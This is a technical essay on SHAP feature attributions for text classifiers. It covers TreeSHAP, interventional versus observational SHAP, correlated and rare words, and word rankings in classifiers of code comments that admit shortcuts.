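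TreeSHAP handles all the groups in one pass down the tree. A group's weight at a leaf is the product of one factor for each word on the path to it. If the word is unknown, the factor is z, the share of training documents that take the branch towards the leaf. If the word is known, the factor is o, which is 1 if the document being explained takes that branch and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the terms (z + ot) for all words on the path gives a polynomial in which the coefficient of tᵏ is the combined weight of all groups of k words.

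For the review with both words, the path to the −1 leaf gives

$$\left(\tfrac12+t\right)\left(\tfrac12+t\right)=\tfrac14+t+t^2$$

The review reaches this leaf with weight 1/4 when no words are known, 1/2 when either one of the two words is known, and 1 when the whole review is known. The two one-word groups therefore have a total weight of 1. The algorithm must keep a separate total for each group size because the Shapley formula weights groups differently depending on their size.

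To find the contribution of "good", TreeSHAP removes its term, which leaves 1/2 + t. With two players, the Shapley weights are 1/2 for both group sizes, so the weighted sum of the coefficients is 3/4. Multiplying this by o − z (here 1/2) and by the leaf's score of −1 gives −0.375. The review leaves the path to the +1 leaf at "not", so the same steps give +0.125 for that leaf. The remaining leaf scores 0, so the total is −0.25, as before.

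Lundberg and colleagues keep the equivalent of these coefficients in a list. A routine called EXTEND adds a word to the list on the way down the tree, and UNWIND removes it. If no path has more than D splits, a leaf has at most D words, and removing each takes up to D steps. The number of steps for one document is therefore proportional to TLD² for T trees with up to L leaves each. The tweet classifier allowed a depth of 30, so each leaf takes up to about 900 steps.

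Later algorithms reduced the running time further. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) cuts it by a factor of D by computing the sums for every subset of a path in advance, but needs memory proportional to 2ᴰ for each leaf, which is about a billion entries at depth 30. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) achieves the same speedup per document without the exponential memory, by working with polynomials directly. Rounding errors can build up in some fast algorithms when trees are deep. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) compares the Shapley value with an alternative, the Banzhaf value, which gives every group equal weight. An algorithm for the Banzhaf value therefore doesn't need to track group sizes, but the shares generally don't add up to the prediction.

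Methods that work for any model sample groups instead, which is slower and gives slightly different answers each time. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to explain one medical dataset with 333 features to reasonable precision. TreeSHAP has no sampling error once the value function and any background data are fixed.

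### Two ways to fill in unknown words

The procedure above is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. It needs no background data because the trained model stores how many training documents went down each branch.

The interventional version uses actual background documents, one at a time. Where the explained document and the background document take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows them. Where they part, it follows both branches and records which document's value led there. The review with both words shows how this works:

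- Compared with a review that has neither word, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −1.
- Compared with a review that has only "good", only "not" differs, and it gets −2.
- Compared with a review that has only "not", only "good" differs, and it gets −1.
- Compared with an identical review, both get 0.

The averages are again −0.25 and −0.75. The computing time for each explained document is proportional to TRL, where R is the number of background documents. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background documents. A word with the same value in the explained document and a background document gets no credit from that comparison. This suits text because two comments with ten distinct words each can differ in at most 20 words, however large the vocabulary.

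The two versions agree here because the words are independent. Now suppose that "not" occurs in 80% of the reviews with "good" and in 20% of those without. Each word still occurs in half of all reviews, but the average score is now −0.3. Two trees can make the same predictions, one by splitting on "good" first and the other by splitting on "not" first. For a review with both words, the SHAP values are:

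| Version | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Path-dependent, "good" first | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Path-dependent, "not" first | +0.05 | −0.75 |

The path-dependent values change with the arrangement of the tree. If "good" comes first, only reviews that contain "good" reach the split on "not", so the counts stored there are 80% and 20%. If "not" comes first, its stored counts come from all reviews and are 50% each. The path-dependent values therefore reflect some correlations and ignore others, depending on which word is higher in the tree. A random forest may contain both arrangements, because training chooses each split from a random selection of words, and its SHAP values then average the two.

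The 2018 paper presented this version of SHAP as a way to estimate the expected prediction given the known features, which would make it observational. The paper's later journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, describes it as an approximation to the interventional expectation. In the example, it gives neither the observational nor the interventional values, because observational SHAP gives −0.25 for "good" and −0.45 for "not" whichever tree one uses.

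The current SHAP library defaults to "auto", which selects the interventional version of TreeSHAP if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. An earlier release listed "interventional" as the default but also switched to the path-dependent version when the user supplied no data. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) also describes the interventional version as the default whenever there is a reference dataset. The tree explainer in shapiq, a library for Shapley interactions, defaults to the path-dependent version. A published ranking that mentions only "TreeSHAP" could therefore come from either version.

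SHAP values from different tree classifiers can be in different units too, because boosted classifiers usually add up log-odds while random forests usually average class probabilities. The interventional version of SHAP can also explain a transformed output, such as a boosted classifier's probability, because it compares the document with one complete background document at a time.

### What one number per word hides

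In the original example with independent words, mean absolute SHAP is 0.25 for "good" and 0.5 for "not". A linear model with coefficients of 0.5 for "good" and −1 for "not" gives the same values, so the ranking can't distinguish it from the tree. In the linear model "good" always raises the output, but in the tree it raises the output when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present. The tree also has no coefficient whose sign could be printed beside the word.

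SHAP interaction values separate the two cases. Lundberg and colleagues start from how much more words i and j add to a group S together than separately:

$$\nabla_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

SHAP averages this amount over all groups of words that contain neither i nor j, using the Shapley weights for a game in which i and j count as one player. Each word gets half of the average as its interaction value. Subtracting all of a word's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect.

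For the review with both words, the only such group is the empty one. The amount is −1 − 0 + 0.5 + 0 = −0.5, so each word's share of the interaction is −0.25. The SHAP value of "good" is also −0.25, so its main effect is zero. "Not" has a main effect of −0.5. Across all four kinds of review, the main effects equal the SHAP values of the least-squares linear model, and the interaction equals the tree's output minus that model's prediction.

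Interaction values are harder to use with a large vocabulary. The tweet classifier has 1,686 words, so each tweet has a matrix of about 2.8 million entries, although an entry is zero if no path in any tree contains both words. Lundberg and colleagues' method runs TreeSHAP twice for each word, once with the word fixed as known and once as unknown. An analyst can save time by computing interactions only for the top-ranked words. A faster check is to plot a word's SHAP values against its feature value in each document. If documents with the same count of "good" have widely different SHAP values, the model is combining "good" with other words. For three-word phrases such as "not very good", an analyst can use shapiq, which can compute exact interactions of any order for tree ensembles.

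### Rare words

Real words rarely occur in half of all documents. If "good" and "not" each occur independently in 10% of the reviews, the same tree gives a different ranking:

| Mean absolute SHAP | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, each word in 50% of reviews | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Linear fit, each word in 50% of reviews | 0 | 0.500 |
| Tree, each word in 10% of reviews | 0.148 | 0.036 |
| Linear fit, each word in 10% of reviews | 0.144 | 0.036 |

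"Good" now ranks first, and the linear fit gives almost the same scores as the tree. Only 1% of the reviews contain both words. In those reviews "not" has a SHAP value of −0.99, but there are too few of them to affect the average much. In sparse text, a tree can therefore capture an important combination of words without visibly changing the global ranking.

Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2023), in *You might think about slightly revising the title*, used TreeSHAP to rank features in a classifier of hedges, the phrases people use to soften what they say. They trained boosted trees on clauses from algebra tutoring sessions between teenagers, using word counts along with grammatical and other features. The trees outperformed a fine-tuned BERT language model on the three types of hedge, with an average F1 score of 79.0 compared with 70.6. The words TreeSHAP ranked highly were mostly plausible,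 such as "sorry" for apologies and "just" for words that reduce certainty. But some features that mattered greatly in a few clauses had little influence on average. Raphalen and colleagues suggest grouping clauses by a feature's SHAP values, which could reveal types of hedge that don't show up in the average.

Only 128 of the 23,156 clauses in Raphalen and colleagues' data were apologies. Among the features for that class, "nine" ranked seventh and "four" twentieth, which they attribute to chance correlations in a small class. The TreeSHAP ranking correctly reflects the trees' use of "nine", but it is not evidence that the word has anything to do with apologising.

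Trees avoid one of the scaling problems of linear models. Multiplying all of a word's values by its inverse document frequency moves the split thresholds but leaves the possible divisions of the training documents unchanged. Dividing by document length can still change the trees, because it can change the order of a word's values across documents. Many implementations let users set a minimum number of documents per leaf. If that minimum is 20, a tree can never split on a word that occurs in only 15 documents, so the word's SHAP value is zero for every document.

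### Near-duplicate words

An ensemble can divide the effect of one signal among several words. Suppose "todo" has the same effect as in the linear example, with a mean absolute SHAP of 0.36, and a second token always occurs with it. In a random forest, some trees split on "todo" and others on the second token. If each token accounts for half of the effect, each scores 0.18, because SHAP values are additive. With three such tokens, each scores 0.12 and ranks below "during", which scored 0.15, although the signal's total effect is still 0.36.

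Boosting may divide the credit less evenly. If two words are exact duplicates, the software may choose the same one in every tree, depending on how it breaks ties. Letting each tree use only a random selection of words spreads the credit again. An analyst who knows which words belong together can add their SHAP values within each document before taking absolute values, since two words in a group may push the prediction in opposite directions. In the example, this restores the score of 0.36 without retraining.

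Raphalen and colleagues suspected that their ranking undervalued pronouns because two tools had counted them as separate features. They attributed this to SHAP's assumption that features are independent. In the forest example, though, the trees divide the signal before anyone computes a SHAP value.

### Intervals for SHAP values

Exact SHAP values can still be unstable, because a few more training documents might change the scores in the leaves. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how far each value could move. They keep the splits fixed and add a small number of imaginary cases whose classes are unknown. If a leaf has N training cases, n of them positive, then adding m such cases puts its probability between n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m). SHAP values are weighted sums of leaf scores, so these limits give an interval for each feature's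 SHAP value.

For a leaf with 4 positive documents out of 5, adding two imaginary documents, both negative or both positive, widens the probability from 80% to a range of 57% to 86%. For a leaf with 400 out of 500, the range is only 79.7% to 80.1%. A rare word that the tree uses to isolate a handful of documents can therefore have a wide interval even if its SHAP value is large.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method with a decision tree for diabetes. For one patient, the absolute SHAP values were 0.137 for glucose and 0.130 for body mass index. Adding two imaginary cases where they would shift the values most gave intervals of 0.133–0.141 for glucose and 0.122–0.135 for body mass index. These intervals overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain, but both stayed clearly above age, at 0.053–0.073. The overlap does not prove that the order can change, because the two extremes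 may require different leaf scores. Zhu and colleagues describe a stricter test that directly bounds the difference between two features, but leave detailed study of it to later work.

They also compared the intervals with the variation across 100 models retrained on random resamples of the data. Features with wider intervals tended to vary more, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests on four datasets, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. One likely reason is that retraining a single tree often changes its splits, which the intervals hold fixed. The datasets had at most 79 features, so the results may not carry over to text, where a resample can easily replace one rare word with another.

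The intervals did little to remove noise from the rankings. Uninformative features with many distinct values tend to receive credit in trees because they offer more places to split. In a simulation with 50 features, five of them informative, ordinary mean absolute SHAP ranked an informative feature above an uninformative one 82% of the time. Using the lower end of each interval raised this to 83%, and using SHAP values based on cases left out of each tree's training raised it to 85%. Among words, this bias should favor common words with length-normalised TF-IDF values, which offer many possible thresholds, over words recorded only as present or absent.

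## Does SHAP handle correlated words better than coefficients do?

Interventional SHAP, the version most people use, handles correlated words no better than coefficients do. For a linear model, it multiplies each coefficient by the word's deviation from its average, so if the model divides an effect arbitrarily between correlated words, SHAP reproduces that division. Observational SHAP shares the effect between them, but it is hard to compute for thousands of words and gives credit to words the model doesn't use. An L2 penalty, or one score for each group of correlated words, solves much of the problem with far less computation.

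### Why the coefficients are unstable

A regression can separate the effects of two words only by using documents that contain one without the other. Suppose two words each occur in 100 of 1,000 comments, and 95 comments contain both. Only ten comments contain exactly one of the words, so a few unusual labels among them can change both coefficients a lot.

In linear regression without a penalty, the variance of each coefficient is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two words. Here ρ is 0.94, which makes the variance about nine times as large as for uncorrelated words. But the errors mostly cancel when the coefficients are added, because when one is too high, the other tends to be too low. The variance of the sum is proportional to 2/(1 + ρ), about half of its value for uncorrelated words. The data therefore determine the words' joint effect much more precisely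 than how that effect is divided between them.

If two words always occur together, the data contain no information about how to divide the weight between them. Coefficients of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all give the same predictions. Training with an L2 penalty gives 1 and 1 (ignoring shrinkage). With an L1 penalty, it may keep either word and drop the other. Without a penalty, even 5 and −3 is possible.

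### Two words that always occur together

The code editor Eclipse inserts the comment "TODO Auto-generated method stub" into functions that a programmer hasn't written yet. Suppose that "auto" and "generated" always occur together, as in this template. The pair appears in 10% of the comments and adds 2 to the log-odds. "Temporary" occurs independently of them, also in 10% of the comments, and has a coefficient of 1.5. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.27 in every case below.

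| Coefficients of "auto" and "generated" | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP | Interventional rank of "temporary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (L2 penalty) | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 (possible with L1) | 0.36 and 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 2 |
| 5 and −3 (possible without a penalty) | 0.90 and 0.54 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 3 |

Interventional SHAP ranks "temporary" first, second or third depending on how training happened to divide the pair's effect between the two words. Ranking by coefficient size gives it the same rank in each case, because the words are equally frequent and each word's SHAP score is therefore the size of its coefficient times 0.18.

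Observational SHAP does not depend on how the model divides the effect between "auto" and "generated". A comment that contains "auto" also contains "generated", so whichever word is added first gets the whole joint effect and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each word half. The drawback is that both words rank below "temporary", even though the pair has a larger effect.

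Most correlated words are not exact duplicates. For two equally frequent present-or-absent words in a linear model, the observational SHAP value of the first is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1d_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2d_1-\beta_1d_2)$$

where d is a word's value minus its mean. The second term is the credit that moves between the words because of their correlation. (*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the same effect for linear models with Gaussian, or bell-shaped, features.) Take coefficients of 2 and 0 and a comment that contains both words. Interventional SHAP gives them 1.8 and 0. Observational SHAP gives 0.95 and 0.85 if the correlation is 0.94, but 1.62 and 0.18 if it is 0.2.

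*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can fully solve the problem. Suppose some retrained models put "auto" above "generated" and others do the reverse. A ranking that always puts "auto" first contradicts some models, and one that matches each model's order changes with retraining. A stable ranking that contradicts none of them has to leave the two words tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models. If half of the L1 models keep "auto" and half keep "generated", the average is 0.18 for each word, the same as observational SHAP gives.

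### Where the claim comes from

The idea that Shapley values cope with correlated features is older than SHAP. It comes from a method that explains how well a regression fits the data, usually measured by R², the share of the label's variance that the model accounts for. The method, called LMG, fits a separate regression to every subset of the features and uses its R² as that subset's payoff. It is named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, whose 1980 book contains the first known mention, according to BHT Berlin's web page for *relaimpo*, a software package that computes it. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) proposed the Shapley value as a remedy for collinearity, meaning strong correlation among a regression's features, and reported that it gives consistent results.

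Suppose that "auto" and "generated" each give an R² of 0.30 alone, and the two together also give 0.30. Whichever word is added first raises R² by 0.30 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each word 0.15. The coefficients in the joint regression could be 1 and 1 or 5 and −3 without changing this result, because the method uses only R².

Even here the shares need careful reading, since 0.15 is half of what either word achieves alone. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) reports from simulations that correlated and irrelevant features can substantially undermine the assumption that such payoffs are additive. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that the method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new model for every subset. Ten words require 1,024 regressions, and thirty require more than a billion.

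Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to align closely with these Shapley regression values, but SHAP explains one fitted model without refitting it. Sundararajan and Najmi treat dividing up R² by retraining as a different problem from explaining a prediction. Shapley regression values are stable because they are calculated by refitting the model and measure only how well it fits, so SHAP does not necessarily share that stability.

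It can carry over to observational SHAP if the model is very good. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and divided the accuracy among the features. The resulting shares agreed with the observational Shapley values of the single full forest. This is expected if a model predicts the true probability of the label, because averaging its predictions given some known features then yields the true probability given those features. A well-trained model that used only those features would predict the same probability. A text classifier with a strong penalty and few positive examples may be far from predicting true probabilities.

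The claim appears more recently in the SHAP library's documentation for linear models, which states that accounting for correlations will "prevent any problems arising from collinearity" and share credit among correlated features. This sentence describes an optional observational mode, which the library has deprecated in favor of a separate object that fills in missing features. A user who passes in only background documents gets the interventional version. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* also says that most explainers use the interventional form.

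*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version of SHAP standard in the field. That description fits Lundberg and Lee's definition better than it fits the software. Sarpong and Commey recommend that authors state which version they computed. Anyone who runs the linear explainer with its usual settings and claims that SHAP has dealt with collinearity is mistaken.

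### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on linear models, first in a simulation with three Gaussian features that have means of zero and coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. They explain an input in which every feature equals 1. If the features are independent, both versions give 1, 2 and 3. If the last two features have a correlation of 0.99, observational SHAP gives them almost 2.5 each. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, its exact values are 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, so the features get nearly equal values despite their different coefficients. Chen and colleagues estimate observational values by sampling groups of features, and stronger correlations require more samples.

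Their second example is a model that predicts the risk of dying within five years, trained on health data from 25,535 people. It uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body-mass index. Interventional SHAP gives body-mass index an attribution of zero. Observational SHAP gives it credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, and including it makes the other features relatively less important.

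An observational ranking therefore depends on which unused features the analyst includes. In the word example with coefficients of 2 and 0, leaving out "generated" raises "auto" from 0.18 to 0.36 and moves it above "temporary", even though the model is unchanged. The choice would matter for sparse text classifiers such as the JMeter one, where about 70% of the words had SHAP values of zero throughout. An analyst would have to decide whether those words should share the credit.

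In the third test, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether loan applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational SHAP values, then set the top features to their averages one by one, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly the feature's interventional SHAP value, so no other ranking can lower them faster. Still, it shows that observational SHAP is a poor guide to changing a model's output, since some of its top features may have no effect on the output.

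Observational SHAP did better in the fourth test. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients, chose 40 genes at random as causes, and simulated a drug response by summing those 40 and adding noise. They trained a Lasso (L1-penalised) model to predict the response and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP. At each position in the list, observational SHAP had found more of the 40 causal genes than interventional SHAP. The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, sometimes the wrong one. Observational SHAP shares that gene's credit with the rest of the group, so the genes the Lasso dropped move up the ranking.

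Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and spreads weight over correlated genes. With this model, interventional SHAP recovered about as many causal genes as observational SHAP had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating observational SHAP values took six hours on a laptop.

The improvement from the Elastic Net came from the coefficients, because interventional SHAP only rescales them. The same should hold for words, so an analyst who wants correlated words to share credit can get most of the benefit by adding an L2 penalty, without SHAP. But the evidence is limited to one dataset with artificial labels, and gene measurements are continuous and dense, unlike word counts.

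### Should a word that the model ignores get credit?

The dispute between the two versions is about features like body-mass index in the mortality model. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) illustrate it with a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second. The two features are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the cases. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Observational SHAP then credits each feature with 0.25, while interventional SHAP gives the ignored feature no credit.

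Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are related in the world. To find out what one input does, one should set it to a value and leave the other inputs at their usual distribution. Observing its value instead changes what one expects the other inputs to be, which mixes in their effects. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's independence assumption produced the right quantity rather than a rough approximation, and it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by modelling correlations.

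Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real model. They trained a Lasso on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the features, but observational SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a feature it does not use.

Frye and colleagues use a fairness example to argue the opposite. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values barely changed. A developer could therefore hide a model's reliance on sex by having it use correlated features instead. Similarly, deleting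 "auto" from a vocabulary removes it from an interventional ranking, although a classifier that keeps "generated" can still make the same predictions.

Aas, Jullum and Løland, in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, also argue that SHAP should account for correlations. They tested several ways of estimating observational SHAP on simulated data. In a linear model with three Gaussian features, the estimates that assumed independence were already worse than the alternatives at correlations just above 0.05. In a test with ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model, the average error was 1.18 with both the independence assumption and TreeSHAP, and 0.20 with the best new method.

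But these errors are distances from the exact observational values, so they measure accuracy only if those values are the right target. Janzing and colleagues found the interventional version more accurate, but they measured errors from the interventional formula for linear models, so neither set of experiments can settle which version is right.

Frye and colleagues tested interventional and observational SHAP on generated data where the correct answer was known independently of either definition. The data had 20 features, and they made 1% of the cases outliers by changing the first five, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five highest. Interventional SHAP failed to do so in a quarter to two thirds of cases, depending on the noise, because mixing values from different cases created new outliers that the detector reacted to. Observational SHAP failed far less often.

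This failure matters less for a linear classifier, because a word contributes the same amount to the log-odds in a realistic comment as in an impossible one. But interventional SHAP still relies on the classifier's scores for imaginary comments that contain "auto" without "generated". No such comment appears in the training data, so the penalty or chance determined those scores.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices have serious drawbacks. Observational SHAP requires a model of how the features are related, and interventional SHAP requires predictions for unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that sets features by intervention but evaluates the model only where data are likely to occur.

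Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and this seems right. A word that the classifier ignores should get zero if the researcher wants to know which words move the classifier's score. But if the researcher wants to know which words are associated with shortcuts, the classifier's arbitrary choice between "auto" and "generated" should not matter. In that case, the researcher can also compare each word with the labels directly. Chen and colleagues similarly note that, for biased models, a simple correlation analysis can also identify stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

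### Can observational SHAP work with a vocabulary?

Observational SHAP needs the expected values of the unknown words for every possible group of known words. The SHAP library's version for linear models assumes that the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The expected values are then linear functions of the known words' values, which the software computes from the words' means and covariances. It repeats this calculation for a random sample of the orders in which words can join the known group, and stores the result in one matrix that it reuses for every document.

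The linear formula is exact when only one present-or-absent word is known, but it can be badly wrong when several are known. Suppose that "remove" and "release" each occur independently in 10% of the comments, and that "after" occurs exactly when both do, as in "remove after release". In a comment with both words, the expected value of "after" is 1, but the formula gives 0.19. With only one of the two words, the expected value is 0, but the formula gives 0.09. With neither, the formula gives −0.01, although a count can't be negative.

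The calculation has to invert the covariance matrix of the known words, which is impossible if two of them always occur together. Software has to merge such words or adjust the matrix first. The matrix also has no inverse when a group contains more words than there are documents.

Computing time is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues needed six hours for 1,000 genes. If the time grows with the cube of the number of features, as it does for inverting a matrix, JMeter's 2,991 words would take about a week. In addition, only the interventional option supports sparse data, according to the SHAP documentation. Text software normally stores documents in a sparse format, which records only the words that occur, because a full table would be almost entirely zeros.

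Another method avoids the Gaussian assumption by averaging the model's predictions over training documents that share the known words. Frye and colleagues could do this because they had only ten yes-or-no features. With a large vocabulary, matching documents quickly run out. If each word occurs independently in 1% of comments, a collection of 507,254 comments (the size of Rantala and colleagues' dataset) would have, on average, about 51 comments containing any two given words and 0.5 containing any three. Once the only match is the comment being explained, the average equals the model's prediction for that comment, and adding more of its words doesn't change it.

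In the extreme case that Sundararajan and Najmi describe, no training example shares any value with the example being explained, so every feature gets equal credit whatever the model does. Text gets closer to this extreme when TF-IDF values depend on document length, because two comments containing the same word often have different values for it. Accepting approximate matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that different tolerances gave different attributions and saw no clear way to choose a tolerance.

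Aas and colleagues combine the two approaches, using similar training cases when up to three features are known and Gaussian-based estimates when more are. They caution that the Gaussian-based estimates have difficulty with categorical features, and that converting these to yes-or-no features can create a very large number of columns. A bag of words already has a column for every word in the vocabulary. Newer methods may not solve this problem. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) assumes continuous features with a smooth probability density, which rules out word counts. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tries models pretrained on tables of data, but a table with thousands of mostly empty columns would be hard for them. For now, observational SHAP looks practical only after an analyst has cut the vocabulary to a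 few dozen words.

### Scoring groups of words

A simpler approach is to score correlated words jointly by adding their interventional SHAP values within each document, as for near-duplicate words in a forest. For "auto" and "generated", the total is 2(x − 0.1) whether the coefficients are 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. The pair's score is 0.36 in all three cases, which correctly ranks it above "temporary" at 0.27. The score is stable because it depends on the sum of the coefficients, which the data determine well, and not on how that sum is split between the words.

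Aas and colleagues propose such totals even for observational SHAP, because a group of correlated features can be important even when none of its members ranks in the top ten. They form the groups by hierarchical clustering, which starts with single features and repeatedly merges the most strongly correlated groups. In a model of mortgage default, this reduced 28 features to 12 groups.

Their method needs a small change to work for words. They measure correlation with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of documents and checks whether both features differ in the same direction. Their formula counts a pair as zero if the documents have the same value, which is usual for words. Two words that always occur together in 10% of comments therefore get a τ of only 0.18, although they are exact duplicates. A version of τ that corrects for ties gives 1, as does the ordinary correlation coefficient.

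Any two words that each occur only once, in the same comment, are perfectly correlated, so clustering will group them even if they are unrelated. A minimum document frequency avoids most of these accidental groups. Synonyms, however, may have no positive correlation. Programmers might write either "hack" or "kludge", for example, but seldom both in one short comment. In that case, neither clustering nor observational SHAP will combine the two words, so an analyst who wants one score for the idea has to group them by meaning.

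The SHAP library offers a grouping option that clusters features by correlation and computes Owen values. An Owen value is a Shapley value with restricted joining orders, in which the members of a group must join one directly after another. For the log-odds of a linear classifier, Owen values equal ordinary SHAP values, so they don't solve collinearity. The library uses the interventional value function here, so each word adds the same amount in every order, and removing some orders doesn't change the average. With coefficients of 2 and 0, "auto" still gets 0.36 and "generated" still gets 0. Adding up the values within the group does help. In tree classifiers, Owen values can differ from ordinary SHAP values, but only if the model has interactions among three or more words.

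How much this matters depends on how many words are strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree classifiers on TF-IDF values for 1,000 words from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. The word rankings of different models had an average rank correlation of 0.905. Only two pairs of words changed order in more than 10% of comparisons between models, and the words in the least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of 0.37 with each other. Explanations of single documents were much less stable, and the top word was unreliable in 60% of them. Most words in ordinary text are only weakly correlated, so an analyst can concentrate on the exceptions, such as words in templates, license notices and fixed phrases.

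## Does SHAP keep project-specific words out of the top ranks?

SHAP does not reliably keep project-specific words out of the top ranks. Mean absolute SHAP ranks rare words low, and many project-specific words are rare when an analyst pools documents from many projects. But it ranks equally rare words of general use just as low, and a common project-specific word can stay near the top. Two studies from 2021 and 2022 checked top-word lists for project-specific words and reached opposite conclusions. One credited SHAP with avoiding such words, and the other faulted it for missing the names of news outlets.

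### Six lists for one project

The claim that SHAP keeps project-specific words out of the top ranks comes from Sridharan and colleagues, who mainly studied class imbalance. Few comments admit a shortcut, so a classifier sees few positive examples in training. Sridharan and colleagues started with 62,566 hand-labelled comments from ten Java projects. Removing 23,511 duplicates and cleaning the data further left 34,424 comments, of which 3,248 admit a shortcut. To examine individual words, they picked one logistic regression, trained on the project JMeter. Of JMeter's 4,029 comments, 314 admit a shortcut, a share close to the average across the ten projects.

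They trained this model in six ways. The baseline used the comments as they were. A second version (COST) gave errors on positive comments more weight. The other four added artificial positive comments until the two classes were the same size. SMOTE, the simplest of these methods, takes two similar positive comments and creates a new one whose word values lie between theirs. ADASYN does this mainly where positive comments are sparse, while BLINE and SVMSMT do it near the boundary between the classes. The baseline found 39% of the admitted shortcuts in the test data, while the other five found 75% to 81%.

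These are the ten words with the highest mean absolute SHAP in each version:

| Rank | Baseline | COST | SMOTE | ADASYN | SVMSMT | BLINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | todo | todo | todo | todo | todo | todo |
| 2 | hack | hack | hack | hack | perhaps | perhaps |
| 3 | file | later | appear | bug | appear | hack |
| 4 | nonjavadoc | file | used | used | doe | used |
| 5 | fix | helper | doe | need | cleaning | could |
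| 6 | later | fix | nonnls | number | fix | exception |
| 7 | helper | one | exception | appear | used | improve |
| 8 | yet | yet | improve | improve | disconnected | wrapped |
| 9 | encoding | nonjavadoc | perhaps | allow | nonnls | always |
| 10 | found | currently | later | reason | note | nonjavadoc |

("Doe" is presumably "does" after the software reduced each word to its base form.)

Sridharan and colleagues expected project-specific words to carry more weight in a model of a single project, a problem they said other researchers had met when using regression coefficients to measure importance. They saw only one project-specific word, "nonnls", in the six lists and concluded, "It appears that SHAP avoids this problem".

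### Did coefficients have the problem?

They cite the study by Rantala and colleagues of comments marked with TODO and similar keywords as evidence of the difficulty with coefficients. But the coefficient ranking in that study contains no project names. After the top five, which include "visit", the next most positive words are "say", "think", "would", "implement" and "fact".

This is probably because Rantala and colleagues removed such words before training. They kept a word only if it occurred in at least five of their 33 repositories, which excluded terms like "abstractauthenticationtoken". They did this to remove misspellings and words tied to a couple of projects, and to make the results more general. Their paper therefore doesn't show what a coefficient ranking looks like without this filter.

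The paper does show that coefficients can favor less common words. Rantala and colleagues drew word clouds from word frequencies, and "remove", "add", "need", "fix" and "check" stood out for the keyword comments. The coefficients instead ranked words highly that were hardly visible in the clouds, such as "refactor" and "perhaps". Rantala and colleagues attribute the difference to TF-IDF. "Refactor" is less common than "fix", but hardly specific to a project.

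A word can also pass the five-repository rule by occurring once in each of four repositories and hundreds of times in a fifth. "Visit", which has the top coefficient in the study, might be such a word. Commons-bcel, a library for analysing compiled Java code, had the highest share of keyword comments, at 8.8%, and many of its function names begin with "visit". If most of the comments with "visit" come from there, the word's coefficient may largely reflect one project. This is a guess, since the published ranking does not break down the word's use by repository.

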